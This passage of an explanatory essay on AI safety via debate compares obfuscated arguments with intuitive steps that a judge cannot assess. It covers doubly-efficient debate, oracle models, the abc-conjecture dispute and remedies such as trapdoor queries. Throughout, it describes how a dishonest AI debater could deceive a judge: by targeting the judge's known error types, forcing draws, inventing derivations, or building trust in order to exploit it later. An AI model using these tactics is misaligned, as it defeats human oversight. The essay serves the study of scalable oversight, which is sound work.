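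In a comment on Zhu's question, Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, work out why its methods succeed and then reason in the same way. Christiano had assumed that a tree could match any computation of size N using only a constant factor more computation. Dai thought the computation needed could easily grow much faster, perhaps faster than any polynomial in N, because the tree might have to untangle opaque algorithms and develop new theory to explain them. For a prover like Ramanujan, that theory might include a good account of how to reason under uncertainty about mathematical facts. In that case, a decomposition would exist but be too long to use.

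Another commenter suggested that the tree could treat any computation it couldn't understand within the budget as a problem. That is cautious, but it means rejecting every true intuition that can't be explained within the budget. A different reply in the wider discussion was that a reasoner may trust an intuition simply because it works, as long as people can check its predictions. This is harder to justify for intuitions that also support claims nobody can check, because a source that is right only where people can check would have the same perfect record as one that is always right. So would a source that was earning trust in order to exploit it later.

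### Translating a language the judge can't read

A proof could eventually replace Ramanujan's intuition, but it is hard to say what would replace intuition in Christiano's translation problem. He imagines training a language model on plenty of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, with no translations between them and no bilingual speakers. The model becomes fluent in both. It seems to have learned enough to explain a Klingon sentence in English, at least roughly, but nobody can tell whether its explanation is right.

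Suppose one debater says that the word "qapla" means "great success" and another says it means "minor success". They could cite passages that use the word, but each passage is only weak evidence, so they would have to average over many. They would also have to agree on what the other words in each passage mean, which may be no easier than settling the original dispute. Christiano adds that a model might be unable to argue this way at all, just as someone who speaks Spanish and English doesn't remember all the documents and conversations from which they learned a word.

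The knowledge behind an intuitive judgement may be real. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues, in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, note that neural networks can sometimes translate between languages with few or no parallel texts. Christiano found the existing techniques impressive, but thought they lagged behind what the models understood and couldn't show a user how uncertain a translation was. A judge choosing between two English explanations still needs a way to tell which is better.

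A reader proposed that each debater write a complete English–Klingon dictionary. The judge would pick a Klingon passage at random and decide which dictionary helped more in understanding it. This would test all of a debater's claims about the language together, so the judge wouldn't have to settle the meaning of any single word. A respondent objected that running many debates with full dictionaries would probably take too many resources, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows. For example, a person translating with a Spanish–English dictionary is a mediocre translator. The respondent preferred a model that answers questions about meaning, which people would test by using its answers to predict the next word. This approach leads to imitative generalization, a proposal to put what a model has learned from data into a form people can use.

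Christiano expected such cases to become common. Much of what a language model knows came from people, so for now a company might find a judge who shares that knowledge. But models that search over plans or write their own code will learn things that no person knows.

### The judgement at the end of every debate

Rafael Harth argues in *Intuition* that both HCH and debate always include a step that by definition nobody can decompose. In a debate, that step is the judge's decision about the final statement, which happens entirely inside the judge's head, even when the debate has reduced a huge argument to one small question.

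Harth's account of intuition explains why this step resists analysis. He considers a person who catches a ball, a person who does a simple sum at once, and a person who feels sure of a mathematical conjecture and finds a short proof two minutes later. In each case the brain reaches a result without showing how. Catching a ball doesn't seem to need an explanation, and most people could justify the sum by addition. The third person might at first attribute the belief to intuition and later cite the proof, even though the proof came too late to have caused the belief. Harth concludes that all thinking consists mostly of hidden steps, and that "intuition" is a word people use when they can't explain a result afterwards, rather than a separate way of thinking.

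Harth calls the operations a person can perform in one such step "cognitive primitives". Most people have a primitive for predicting where a ball will land. A professional chess player has many for judging how promising a position is, and Ramanujan had a very complicated one for coming up with possible solutions to certain problems. Harth is describing what people notice in their own thinking, and he doesn't claim that each primitive corresponds to a physical part of the brain.

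On this view, the expert's insight and the judge's verdict are the same kind of thing. An intuitive step arises when the debater has a primitive that the judge lacks and can't replace it with ones the judge has. The judge could try to acquire it, but Harth thinks new primitives usually come from talent and from seeing many examples. He doubts that the popular figure of 10,000 hours to master a field is literally true, but says anything close to it would be far too long for a debate. An expert judge would start with more primitives but still couldn't add many.

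Harth thinks this matters less for debate than for HCH, because following an argument takes fewer skills than finding one. For example, the judge who checked the inference about free functors did not need to know any category theory.

### When the final step does harm

Every debate ends in a judgement that isn't broken down further, so such a judgement can't be a failure in itself. In the debate about counting primes, the judge reliably decides whether one number is prime. The final judgement does harm when the judge isn't competent to assess the particular statement in question. A judge who knows little about the subject may still be able to assess that statement correctly, and one who knows the subject well may get it wrong.

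Proofs about the rules of debate can't establish this competence. Barnes told Filan that researchers can prove things about the structure of the game and how play will go, but must then assume that the judge will make the right decision if the rules provide everything needed to make it.

A high average score on similar questions wouldn't justify that assumption, because the debaters influence which question the judge faces. Suppose a judge is right about 95 kinds of step out of 100. A dishonest debater can learn which five kinds the judge gets wrong and put its false claims in steps of those kinds. It can also attack an honest argument at a true step of one of those kinds, which the judge will reject. The honest debater can avoid this attack only if it can support its answer without such a step.

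A judge who recognised the gap could call a draw, which would at least avoid rewarding the wrong side. But Barnes said her group worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, because a method that constantly produced draws would be unusable.

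## A formal model that separates the two failures

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, sets out a mathematical model of debate that makes the difference between the two failures easier to state. The model uses oracles, which in complexity theory are black boxes that answer a query in one step. A program can use an oracle's answer without containing any account of how the oracle reached it. One oracle in the model stands for human judgement, and another for what the AI debaters have learned.

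### Doubly-efficient debate

The model builds on *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which starts with the problem of training a language model to draft contracts. Companies and governments have lost millions over misplaced commas, so every passage has to be right. But having lawyers read an entire contract for each training example would cost too much.

The oracle for human judgement, H, answers yes-or-no questions. A task is a program, meaning a list of instructions, some of which require queries to H. The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that meet certain criteria, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so that instruction needs a query to H for each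 study. Carrying out a program of T steps with real people could require up to T human judgements.

The debate replaces nearly all of them:

1. One debater writes out every step of the program, including its prediction of how a person would answer each query to H.
2. The opponent points to one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, with at most one query to H. If the step is right, the first debater wins, and if it is wrong, the opponent wins.

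When the first debater's answer is correct, it can write out the true computation, and any step the opponent picks will pass. When the answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to the correct answer. The opponent can find the mistake by running the program and comparing the two versions. In both cases the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, little more than it takes to solve the problem. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

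Real people answer only the judge's query, so a long contract needs no more human judgements than a short one. The method is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable workload.

Another version of the protocol repeatedly halves the computation, much like the debate about counting primes. Obfuscation can't arise there, because the opponent can run each half and see which one contains the mistake.

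People often disagree, so the paper also covers an H whose answers vary. The first debater might predict that three-quarters of raters would find a flaw in a certain study. If the opponent disputes this, the judge polls raters to see whether the true share is close enough to the prediction. The method works only if the final answer is stable, as the average of a population's yes-or-no answers is. It fails if the question is whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, because a single wrong answer reverses the result.

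The paper measures this sensitivity with a number K. An error in the predictions can change the probability of the final answer by at most K times the size of the error. The size of the poll depends on K and not on T, but it can still be very large. For K = 1, the constants printed in the paper give about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step.

The judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation built from simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent names a gate whose output is wrong. With about a million gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate the opponent named, and three for that gate's claimed output and two inputs. This is a count of bits of the debate, not of human judgements, and it assumes debaters with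 unlimited computing power, who could easily find a flaw.

### Adding what the debaters have learned

Doubly-efficient debate still requires a debater to write out all T steps in a form that people could check. An AI system may be able to reach the answer in far fewer steps by using heuristics that people don't share. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore add a second oracle, D, for the debaters' heuristics, and allow both oracles to answer "I don't know". D can answer every question H can, and some that H can't.

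Both debaters use the same D. Prover-estimator debate makes a similar assumption. Irving explains in comments on that protocol that the assumption corresponds to the debaters being the same model or similar models.

The model assumes that a program can reproduce any answer of D using only queries to H. This rules out the possibility that D is so far ahead of H that no protocol can connect them. A function c gives the program's length, so reproducing the answer to a query of length n takes about c(n) steps that people can judge.

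Suppose the caffeine review covers 1,000 studies. A debater can tell from experience whether each study is sound, but a judge would need to check 1,000 small things about each one, such as the sample size and how the researchers assigned students to groups. Writing out the whole review in a form the judge could check would take 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 steps.

Recursion appears to avoid nearly all of this work. The first debater lists its 1,000 verdicts, and the opponent disputes one. The first debater writes out the 1,000 checks behind that verdict, and the opponent disputes one of those. The judge settles that check with one query to H. The first debater has written about 2,000 steps instead of a million. If each check had to be split into 1,000 smaller ones, a third round would bring the total to about 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

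### How obfuscation cancels the saving

The saving depends on the opponent knowing which verdict to dispute. Suppose instead that D returns "I don't know" for all 1,000 studies, and the dishonest debater writes "sound" beside every one anyway. The conclusion depends on all the studies, and exactly one is unsound. The opponent knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but can't use D to find the unsound study.

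If the opponent guesses, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the study with the flaw. To be sure of finding it, the opponent has to go through the checks for every study, which again takes a million steps. The RSA-2048 argument has the same structure, with ranges of numbers in place of studies.

D's "I don't know" answers complicate the model's description of the simulating program. If the program reproduced them along with every yes or no, the opponent could dispute any study, because the checks would show that D had no answer and therefore that the dishonest debater had made one up. For obfuscation to work as described, the longer version must instead settle whether the study is sound, even though D can't, just as enough division settles any range in the RSA-2048 argument.

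A thousandfold increase in computing power would therefore help the honest debater in the caffeine example by letting it check every study. One reply in the discussion below the 2024 post suggests that weak forms of obfuscation are common. For example, a debater asked for the best of something may offer the best it has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up something better. In most such cases an opponent with more resources can win, and the judge can see whether the verdict changes when one side gets more resources. Factoring is harder to deal with because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is so wide.

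### Where the intuitive step belongs

An intuitive step is a query that D can answer and H cannot, and for which no feasible program built from queries to H can replace D. This definition is an inference from the model. Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that such a program exists, so an intuitive step is a case where their assumption fails.

Suppose that in the caffeine review, both debaters can tell from long experience that the data in one study look invented. The dishonest debater lists the study as sound. The opponent knows which verdict to dispute and does so at once. The dishonest debater should then write out the checks behind its verdict, but no list of reasonable length would settle whether the data are genuine. If the judge has to rule on the verdict directly, H answers "I don't know".

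The table compares the two failures with a case in which recursion works.

| Case | Does D know the answer? | Does H know the answer? | Can the debaters write it out for the judge? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion works | Yes | No | Yes, in about 1,000 steps | The opponent disputes the right verdict, and the judge settles one small check |
| Obfuscated argument | No | No | Yes for one study, but all 1,000 would take a million steps | The opponent doesn't know which verdict to dispute |
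| Intuitive step | Yes | No | No, or only at far too great a length | The opponent disputes the right verdict, but the judge can't assess it |

A debate also fails at an intuitive step if a short program exists but the debaters don't know it, because the first debater has to write out the program's steps.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges the limit behind this failure, which is that its theorems apply only if the debaters can write reasoning that people could check with enough care and time. It leaves open what to do about a powerful AI system whose computation is fairly short but has no polynomial-length version that people can verify.

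### Why a decomposition can exist and still be useless

Brown-Cohen and Irving use the extended Church–Turing thesis to answer the objection that some computations have no version, however long, made of steps that people can judge. According to the thesis, a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. If the original takes n steps, the simulation takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Human judgement is a computation, and so is an AI system's work. Anyone who accepts the thesis should therefore expect the version that people can judge to be at most polynomially longer than the AI system's own computation.

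The longer version may still be too long to use, and Brown-Cohen and Irving don't claim otherwise. Complexity theorists usually count any polynomial as efficient, but in practice the power matters. At n², 1,000 steps become a million, which a computer can easily write out, but at n⁴ they become a trillion, and training would require this for debate after debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving mention n¹⁰⁰ as a possibility, which would turn a computation of only ten steps into one of 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

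The extended Church–Turing thesis also doesn't guarantee the kind of steps a judge needs. A neural network's arithmetic, worked out by hand, would satisfy the thesis without showing that the network's answer is right. Irving's later post on human error rules this out by requiring that the compute-intensive program give a safe answer when run in full. A decomposition is useful to a judge only if it meets this condition and is short enough to write. The thesis doesn't guarantee either, so intuitive steps can exist even if it is true.

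### Why human judgement has to remain a black box

H is an oracle, so a protocol may query it but may not inspect how it works, which rules out some powerful methods. A result in complexity theory relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle's answers are. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that results about interactive proofs matter for AI safety only if they relativise, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from this position. The reason for it is that a protocol can use a person's answers, but nobody has a formula for the person that the protocol could rewrite.

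Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, the best-known theorem about interactive proofs, does not relativise. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a single powerful prover, which may be lying. The theorem states that one prover is enough for every problem in PSPACE, the same class that the 2018 paper obtained for debate, so the second debater seems unnecessary.

The proof of the theorem turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). When x and y are 0 or 1, these expressions give the same results as the logic. But the verifier can also evaluate them at other values, such as 5 or 12, in a number system called a finite field. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if the prover gives a false polynomial, the verifier will almost certainly notice a discrepancy at a random point.

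This doesn't work when the computation includes a human judgement. A computer can store a contract clause as a string of zeros and ones, and a person can judge whether the clause is fair. If the verifier replaces a zero with a 5, the string no longer represents a clause, and the person has nothing to judge. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* examined why the new interactive proofs failed to relativise, after they had led many people to reconsider the importance of relativisation.

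Debate doesn't need the arithmetic, because the judge evaluates only the debaters' exchange. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE works the same way whatever H contains, so it relativises. Adding a competing debater makes up for the verifier's inability to look inside the oracle.

Chen and colleagues would prefer to do without the second debater, because debate assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. But they cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover interactive proof works for all computations that use an oracle. If a computation makes many queries to a random oracle and its result depends on every answer, the verifier would have to check every answer.

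A single prover can be enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover commits to all its answers before the verifier checks some at random. If the computation can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers, the verifier checks 200. When more than 1% are wrong, the chance that all 200 pass is at most about 13%, and repeating the check reduces it further.

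The obfuscated caffeine review is not robust in this sense, because one wrong verdict in 1,000 changes its conclusion.

Chen and colleagues also show that a single query can be enough if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. They suggest that the oracle might represent a database, which a standard method can convert into such a polynomial, but nobody has a similar formula for human judgement.

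A protocol that relativises can still fail in both of the ways described here. A model with H as its only oracle represents the limits of human judgement but not the limits of what the debaters have learned, so it needs D. Relativisation also can't correct an H that is systematically wrong.

In the model Chen and colleagues use, the verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to run it. They leave open the case in which the verifier has no description, as when people train an AI system to do something they don't know how to do themselves. A judge facing an intuitive step is in much the same position, because the judge can ask for D's answer but has no procedure for reaching it.

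## Why the two failures are confused, and how to tell them apart

In the formal model, the debaters either know which step is false or they don't, but this distinction is less clear in real debates. In both failures, the honest debater is sure of the right answer but can't write out an argument that the judge can check, so the judge hears two confident, contradictory reports. An honest debater trying to escape one failure can also end up in the other.

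### From an intuition to an argument nobody can search

Suppose a debater says that an energy argument is the better way to solve a physics problem, and its only reason is that energy arguments have worked before. Barnes told Filan that in an ordinary debate, the debater would say how well the method did on each half of its training data, and the opponent would challenge whichever figure was false.

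This would work if the debaters had perfect memories. Suppose the training data held 100,000 physics problems with answers, and the debater claims that energy arguments solved 80,000 of them when the real number is 70,000. When it splits the problems into two halves and gives a count for each, the counts must add up to 80,000, so at least one is too high. The opponent challenges that half, the debater splits it again, and after 17 halvings a single problem is left. The judge looks up the answer and sees that the energy argument got it wrong. The intuition would be about as easy to check as the count of primes.

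Real debaters won't remember how the method did on each problem. Barnes said a reasonably efficient model would have thrown that information away, and she called the task "another one of those computationally intractable things". A debater that remembers only a success rate of about 70% has to guess that each half contains 35,000 successes. If the problems were in random order, the true count for each half would typically differ from this by several dozen, so even an honest debater would state false counts. The judge couldn't punish errors of that size without punishing honest debaters, but tolerating them would let a dishonest debater add a little to every count.

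A large exaggeration is still easy to catch, because it makes many of the smaller claims false. The judge could test the energy method on 200 problems chosen at random. At ten minutes each, this would take about 33 hours and would usually give the success rate to within six percentage points, enough to tell 80% from 70%. To tell 71% from 70%, the judge would need about 8,000 problems and more than 1,300 hours, and would then need a new test for the next disputed intuition.

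*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same gap in language models. The argument that people can judge might be as long as a model's entire pre-training dataset, while the heuristic the model learned from that data takes only a few steps. A commenter on the post called "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data" a central kind of argument for debate to handle. The commenter saw some hope, because a debater that lied about a language might soon contradict itself, even when a model has learned to translate without any parallel texts.

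In the formal model's terms, the debaters could answer the original question about energy and forces, but the judge couldn't assess their answer. Splitting the question by past results replaces it with thousands of questions that the judge could check but the debaters can't answer. This turns the intuitive step into an argument in which a flaw can go undetected.

### From a hidden flaw to an expert's suspicion

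The opposite conversion begins when an honest debater can't find the flaw in a large argument but can still attack the argument as a whole. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether this kind of argument hides flaws. The reply agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that the honest debater could always justify its suspicion. The debater might be suspicious because it has solved many physics problems and feels that this approach will get messy, while another feels cleaner.

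The whole debate now depends on that one feeling. Both debaters know which single claim is in dispute, so the judge doesn't have to search thousands of steps for a possible error. But a judge who has never solved such problems can't assess that claim. The reply added that an argument may succeed even if an expert finds it suspicious, when the expert can't explain the suspicion to the judge.

Sometimes the honest debater can explain its suspicion, as in the debate about RSA-2048. But Barnes and Christiano's conditions for the obfuscated argument problem also cover a sound argument that a debater could search for flaws, but only without being able to show the judge that such a search is possible. That argument fails because the judge can't assess one claim, which is an intuitive step. This overlap helps explain why people confuse the two failures.

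One conversion can also follow the other. If the judge asks why it should be suspicious of messy arguments, the honest debater may answer that most arguments that felt like this turned out to be wrong. This answer is another claim about a long record that the debater no longer remembers.

### Is an intuition just a very long argument?

These conversions are consistent with two accounts of what an intuition is. On one account, it is the conclusion of an argument that runs through the training data, and the debaters fail to give that argument only because it is very long. Barnes's remark about computationally intractable things fits this account, as does the comment on learning from many relevant examples. If this account is right, the two failures have the same cause, and a protocol that could handle long arguments might handle intuitions too.

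On the other reading, intuition is a separate kind of knowledge that debate can't extract. Barnes and Christiano's distinction between step-by-step reasoning and generalizing from data suggests this reading, and so do the two directions they proposed for further work. One was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws. The other was to find grounds for trusting a model's learned heuristics without verifying them in each debate. Barnes told Filan that her group had fixed problems such as ambiguity by changing the rules of debate, but that this sort of knowledge needed a completely different approach. She didn't choose firmly between the readings, though, since earlier in the interview she said that debate doesn't work well for such knowledge, or is at least extremely inefficient at extracting it.

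The first reading is convincing when an intuition amounts to a success rate, but someone has to decide which past examples are relevant. A novice might count every past problem with a slope as similar to the current one, while an expert would count problems in which energy is conserved, including some with no slope. The two would get different success rates from the same data. If the expert can't explain the grouping, the long argument still contains an intuitive step, and a perfect memory wouldn't remove it.

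Some intuitions also have no record of successes to count. The model that learned English and Klingon from separate texts was never shown a translation marked right or wrong. Its evidence is spread across all of both languages, and it is unclear what a debater would put in each half of the data.

The second reading is safer for designing a debate. Debaters can argue only from what they know at the time, and the judge can't use evidence that a network learned from in training and then discarded. The first reading still matters because it implies that some intuitions could become checkable if the debaters had the right records.

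### Four questions for a failed debate

No published test separates the two failures. The four questions below are based on the definitions and examples discussed so far, and no experiment has tested them.

1. Can either debater name the step it rejects?
2. Does the gap between the debaters' probabilities shrink as they split the argument?
3. Would more search settle the dispute?
4. Would an expert judge settle it?

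An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can't name the false step. At an intuitive step it can, and will usually go straight there.

The second question is whether the disagreement shrinks as the debaters split the main claim into subclaims. In the formal logic example, the honest debater gives the main claim a probability of zero, but gives each subclaim 50% after one split and about 97% after five. By then it barely disagrees with its opponent about any single claim. With an intuitive step, the disagreement remains in full in one subclaim. Two physicists might agree about everything else in a problem, yet one might put the chance that energy is the better method at 90% and the other at 10%.

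A shrinking gap doesn't show who is right, because one of Barnes and Christiano's trees for a correct answer had similarly small disagreements.

More search would expose the flaw in an obfuscated argument, but the amount required may be infeasible. At an intuitive step, the honest debater has already found what it was looking for, so searching the argument further doesn't help. Only re-examining the original evidence might.

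An expert judge helps with an intuitive step because they can assess it. But they are no better at finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument than the honest debater, who is usually also an expert and can't find it. The judge may still reject the argument because, like the honest debater, they feel that it looks wrong as a whole. The fourth question is therefore unreliable unless the judge also says which step is false.

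| Case | Can a debater name the step? | Does the gap shrink? | Would more search settle it? | Would an expert judge settle it? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of RSA-2048 | No | Yes | Yes, but the search is infeasible | No, the expert can't find the factors either | Obfuscated argument |
| Large, untidy program | No | Yes | Often, through testing and line-by-line review | An expert would share the suspicion but might not find the bug | Obfuscated argument, with an intuitive reason to suspect it |
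| Energy or forces | Yes | No | Only by going back over past problems | Yes, if the expert knows this type of problem | Intuitive step |
| Mochizuki's claimed proof | Yes, since 2018 | No | More study hasn't, but a complete formal proof would | The two sides disagree about who counts as an expert | Resembles an intuitive step, but may be an ordinary error |

The factoring argument and the choice of physics method give clear answers, but the program shows how both failures can appear in one dispute. Suppose a programmer submits a single 2,000-line function and says it works. If each line independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 14%. A reviewer can therefore be fairly sure that the function has a bug while having almost no doubt about any particular line. The programmer may not know where the bug is either.

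The reviewer could be suspicious without doing a calculation like this. Experienced programmers distrust code that does everything in one place because they have seen such code fail. Another programmer would probably accept that distrust as a reason to send the code back. A judge who has never written a program would have only the reviewer's word for it, and the programmer could reply that long functions are normal in this kind of work. The bug is hidden in an obfuscated argument, but the reviewer's best objection to that argument is an intuitive step. More testing could bypass the disagreement by finding an input on which the program fails, because anyone can see that failure.

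These questions are more useful to a researcher who knows the right answer than to a judge during a debate, because a dishonest debater can imitate either failure. It can claim that a sound argument has a flaw it can't locate, or pick a true step and insist that any expert would see it is false.

### The dispute over the abc conjecture

A long dispute in mathematics is harder to classify. The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with the product of the different prime numbers that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the product is 30, slightly less than c. The conjecture limits how often c can be much larger than the product: for any power greater than 1, only finitely many such triples have c larger than the product raised to that power.

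In 2012 the Kyoto mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki claimed to have proved the abc conjecture using his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had set out in four long papers. For years the dispute resembled one about an obfuscated argument. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) quotes a December 2017 blog post in which Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote that mathematicians were very reluctant to say there was a problem with the argument because they couldn't point to a definite error. The mathematician Brian Conrad said that nobody outside Mochizuki's circle had been willing to say, even off the record, that they were confident the proof was complete. The comparison is loose, because the doubters weren't certain that the argument was wrong, and the conjecture may be true even if this proof fails.

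In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German mathematicians, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof, and that the problem was too severe for small changes to rescue the strategy. They located the problem near the end of the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, so the critics could now name the step they rejected.

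Naming the step didn't bring the two sides closer. Mochizuki (2018) replied in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTCH)* that the critics had raised vague doubts without proving their negative claims, or even sketching how such proofs would go. Scholze and Stix had found no valid argument at the crucial point, so each side wanted the other to supply the missing steps.

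Another defender, Ivan Fesenko, argued that people should disregard sceptical experts who hadn't spent two years continuously studying the theory, according to the blog post *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*. The post objected that a clear technical answer to Scholze and Stix would do more to change minds. Like Fesenko, Mochizuki appeals to experience in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), where he contrasts professional training with "hallucinations" of the kind ChatGPT produces.

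When someone says that a step takes years of study to understand, a judge from outside the field has little way to test this claim. Some steps do take years, but defenders of a broken proof could say the same, and could answer any expert's objection by saying the expert hadn't studied enough. If only people who accept the theory count as having understood it, an expert judge can't provide an independent check.

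The answers to the four questions therefore fit both an intuitive step and an ordinary error that one side refuses to accept. Which one it is depends on whether the defenders know something they have failed to convey. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) takes a position between the two sides. He considers Mochizuki's proof incomplete but says his own papers provide a sound version of the theory. In his view, Scholze and Stix noticed a real problem but were wrong to conclude that the structures the proof needs can't exist.

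The matter was still open in 2026. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes a deadlock in which much of the field regards the conjecture as unproved and the theory as flawed, and hardly any expert will comment. The main new development is an attempt to write the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) describes the project, which ZEN Mathematics Center, a Japanese institute, launched with partners in the Netherlands and Canada. The center says that mathematicians worldwide have yet to reach a consensus on the theory.

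In a July interim report, Project LANA (2026) concentrated on the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, the part of the argument that Scholze and Stix had questioned. It isolated a specific problem, whether two constructions at the final stage are compatible, which is narrower than whether the corollary is true. Eight years after Scholze and Stix named the step, it is still being split into smaller ones.

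If somebody completes the abc proof in Lean, that will show that the disputed step can be broken into checkable steps. Length alone needn't prevent this. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean organisations verified a proof of 17 million lines within about a day, using several independent checking programs. No person could search an argument of that size for a single flaw, but obfuscation isn't a danger when a computer can check every line. The difficulty with the abc proof is writing the lines. Failure to write them wouldn't refute Mochizuki, because a valid step may take years to formalise.

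### When the remedy doesn't fit the failure

Someone who mistakes an intuitive step for an obfuscated argument will give the debaters more computing power or ask them to split the claim further. Neither helps a debater that can already identify the wrong step but has no smaller steps to offer. Pressing it for smaller steps may do harm. A debater that prefers energy arguments because of long experience might invent a derivation to satisfy the judge. If the judge accepts it, the verdict may be right, but the judge has checked reasons unrelated to why the debater was right. A dishonest debater can invent a derivation too, so training would reward whichever debater sounded better.

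The opposite mistake is to blame an obfuscated argument on the judge's lack of experience. An expert judge won't find the factors of RSA-2048 either, and a senior programmer who reads a sample of the 2,000 lines will probably find nothing wrong. This may be worse than leaving a layperson uncertain, because people will now believe that an expert has checked the argument. Trusting a debater's sense that an argument looks messy is no safer, since a dishonest debater can claim the same.

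In the abc dispute, the choice of remedy depends on which side is right. If the defenders are right, two years of study could give a sceptic the understanding that the papers failed to convey, but if the critics are right, the study would be wasted and anyone it persuaded would have learned to overlook an error. Lean is useful to both sides because they don't have to agree on a diagnosis before using it. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents Lean as a means of communication as well as verification. It includes a skeleton of Lean code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12, but the details still to be filled in are the ones the two sides disagree about.

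## Remedies for obfuscated arguments

An honest debater loses to an obfuscated argument because it has to name a flaw that it can't find. The simplest remedy is to make the dishonest debater write out its whole argument, but this took a million steps in the caffeine review, compared with about 2,000 for the recursive debate.

Checking a random sample takes less work but works badly when a few words matter more than all the rest. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws with a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, more than the legislators who passed them realised. If a law has 1,000 clauses and two of them contain such phrases, someone who reads 50 clauses at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two.

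Choosing subclaims at random does even worse in a recursive debate, where the flaw may lie several levels down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this makes training inefficient. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate lasts six rounds, the dishonest debater would lose only about once in a million debates.

Random checks work better if the judge accepts only arguments whose conclusions would still hold if many steps were wrong. But this rule excludes correct arguments that need every step, including most mathematical proofs. Someone also has to work out how many steps can be wrong before an argument's conclusion fails.

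### Planting a problem with a known answer

In the debate about RSA-2048, the dishonest debater claims to know that one range after another contains no factor. Its opponent can't refute any of these claims directly, but might be able to show that the dishonest debater has no way of knowing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a test. The opponent picks two large primes, multiplies them, and shows the product to a copy of the dishonest debater that hasn't seen the debate. It then asks the copy whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The opponent knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy claims to know and gets it wrong, the opponent has shown that it lied about what it knows. If the copy answers correctly, the opponent must dispute a step of the original argument.

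The post calls the planted problem a trapdoor query. The challenger must be able to create the problem together with its answer, even though nobody could solve it unaided, and the opponent must be unable to tell planted problems from the ones in the debate. If the challenger chose its primes carelessly, the copy might recognise the planted number and admit that it didn't know, while the dishonest debater went on claiming to know about RSA-2048.

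Some problems are impossible to plant. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover the input from the string. Suppose the debaters are given x and must find a w such that x and w together hash to a fixed string, such as all zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w, but finding one takes an enormous search. The challenger would have to do this search itself before it could plant the problem.

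Letting the target be any string removes the difficulty. The challenger can then pick x and w at random, compute their hash, and use it as the target, so it knows a solution that its opponent can't find.

The post also describes a broader rule, under which the challenger picks a problem and a possible solution at random. If the solution fails, the challenger switches to the opposite problem, for which the same solution works. But the opposite of an easy problem may be intractable. For example, finding a short path between two points in a network is easy, but there is no known efficient way to find a long path that never visits the same point twice. Under this rule, an honest debater would have to answer both kinds of question.

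A reader made the simpler objection that the copy could just say it doesn't know. According to the reply, this would count against the debater only if the planted problem was as hard as the original, and nobody knew how to define that similarity usefully. The reply also included a mention of a different, forthcoming protocol with better properties. Prover-estimator debate appeared the following year.

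### Prover-estimator debate

In this protocol, one debater, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to assign each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses which subclaim to debate next, whereas in earlier protocols the opponent made that choice.

In the revised version of July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

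1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover's expected reward at this point is higher the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
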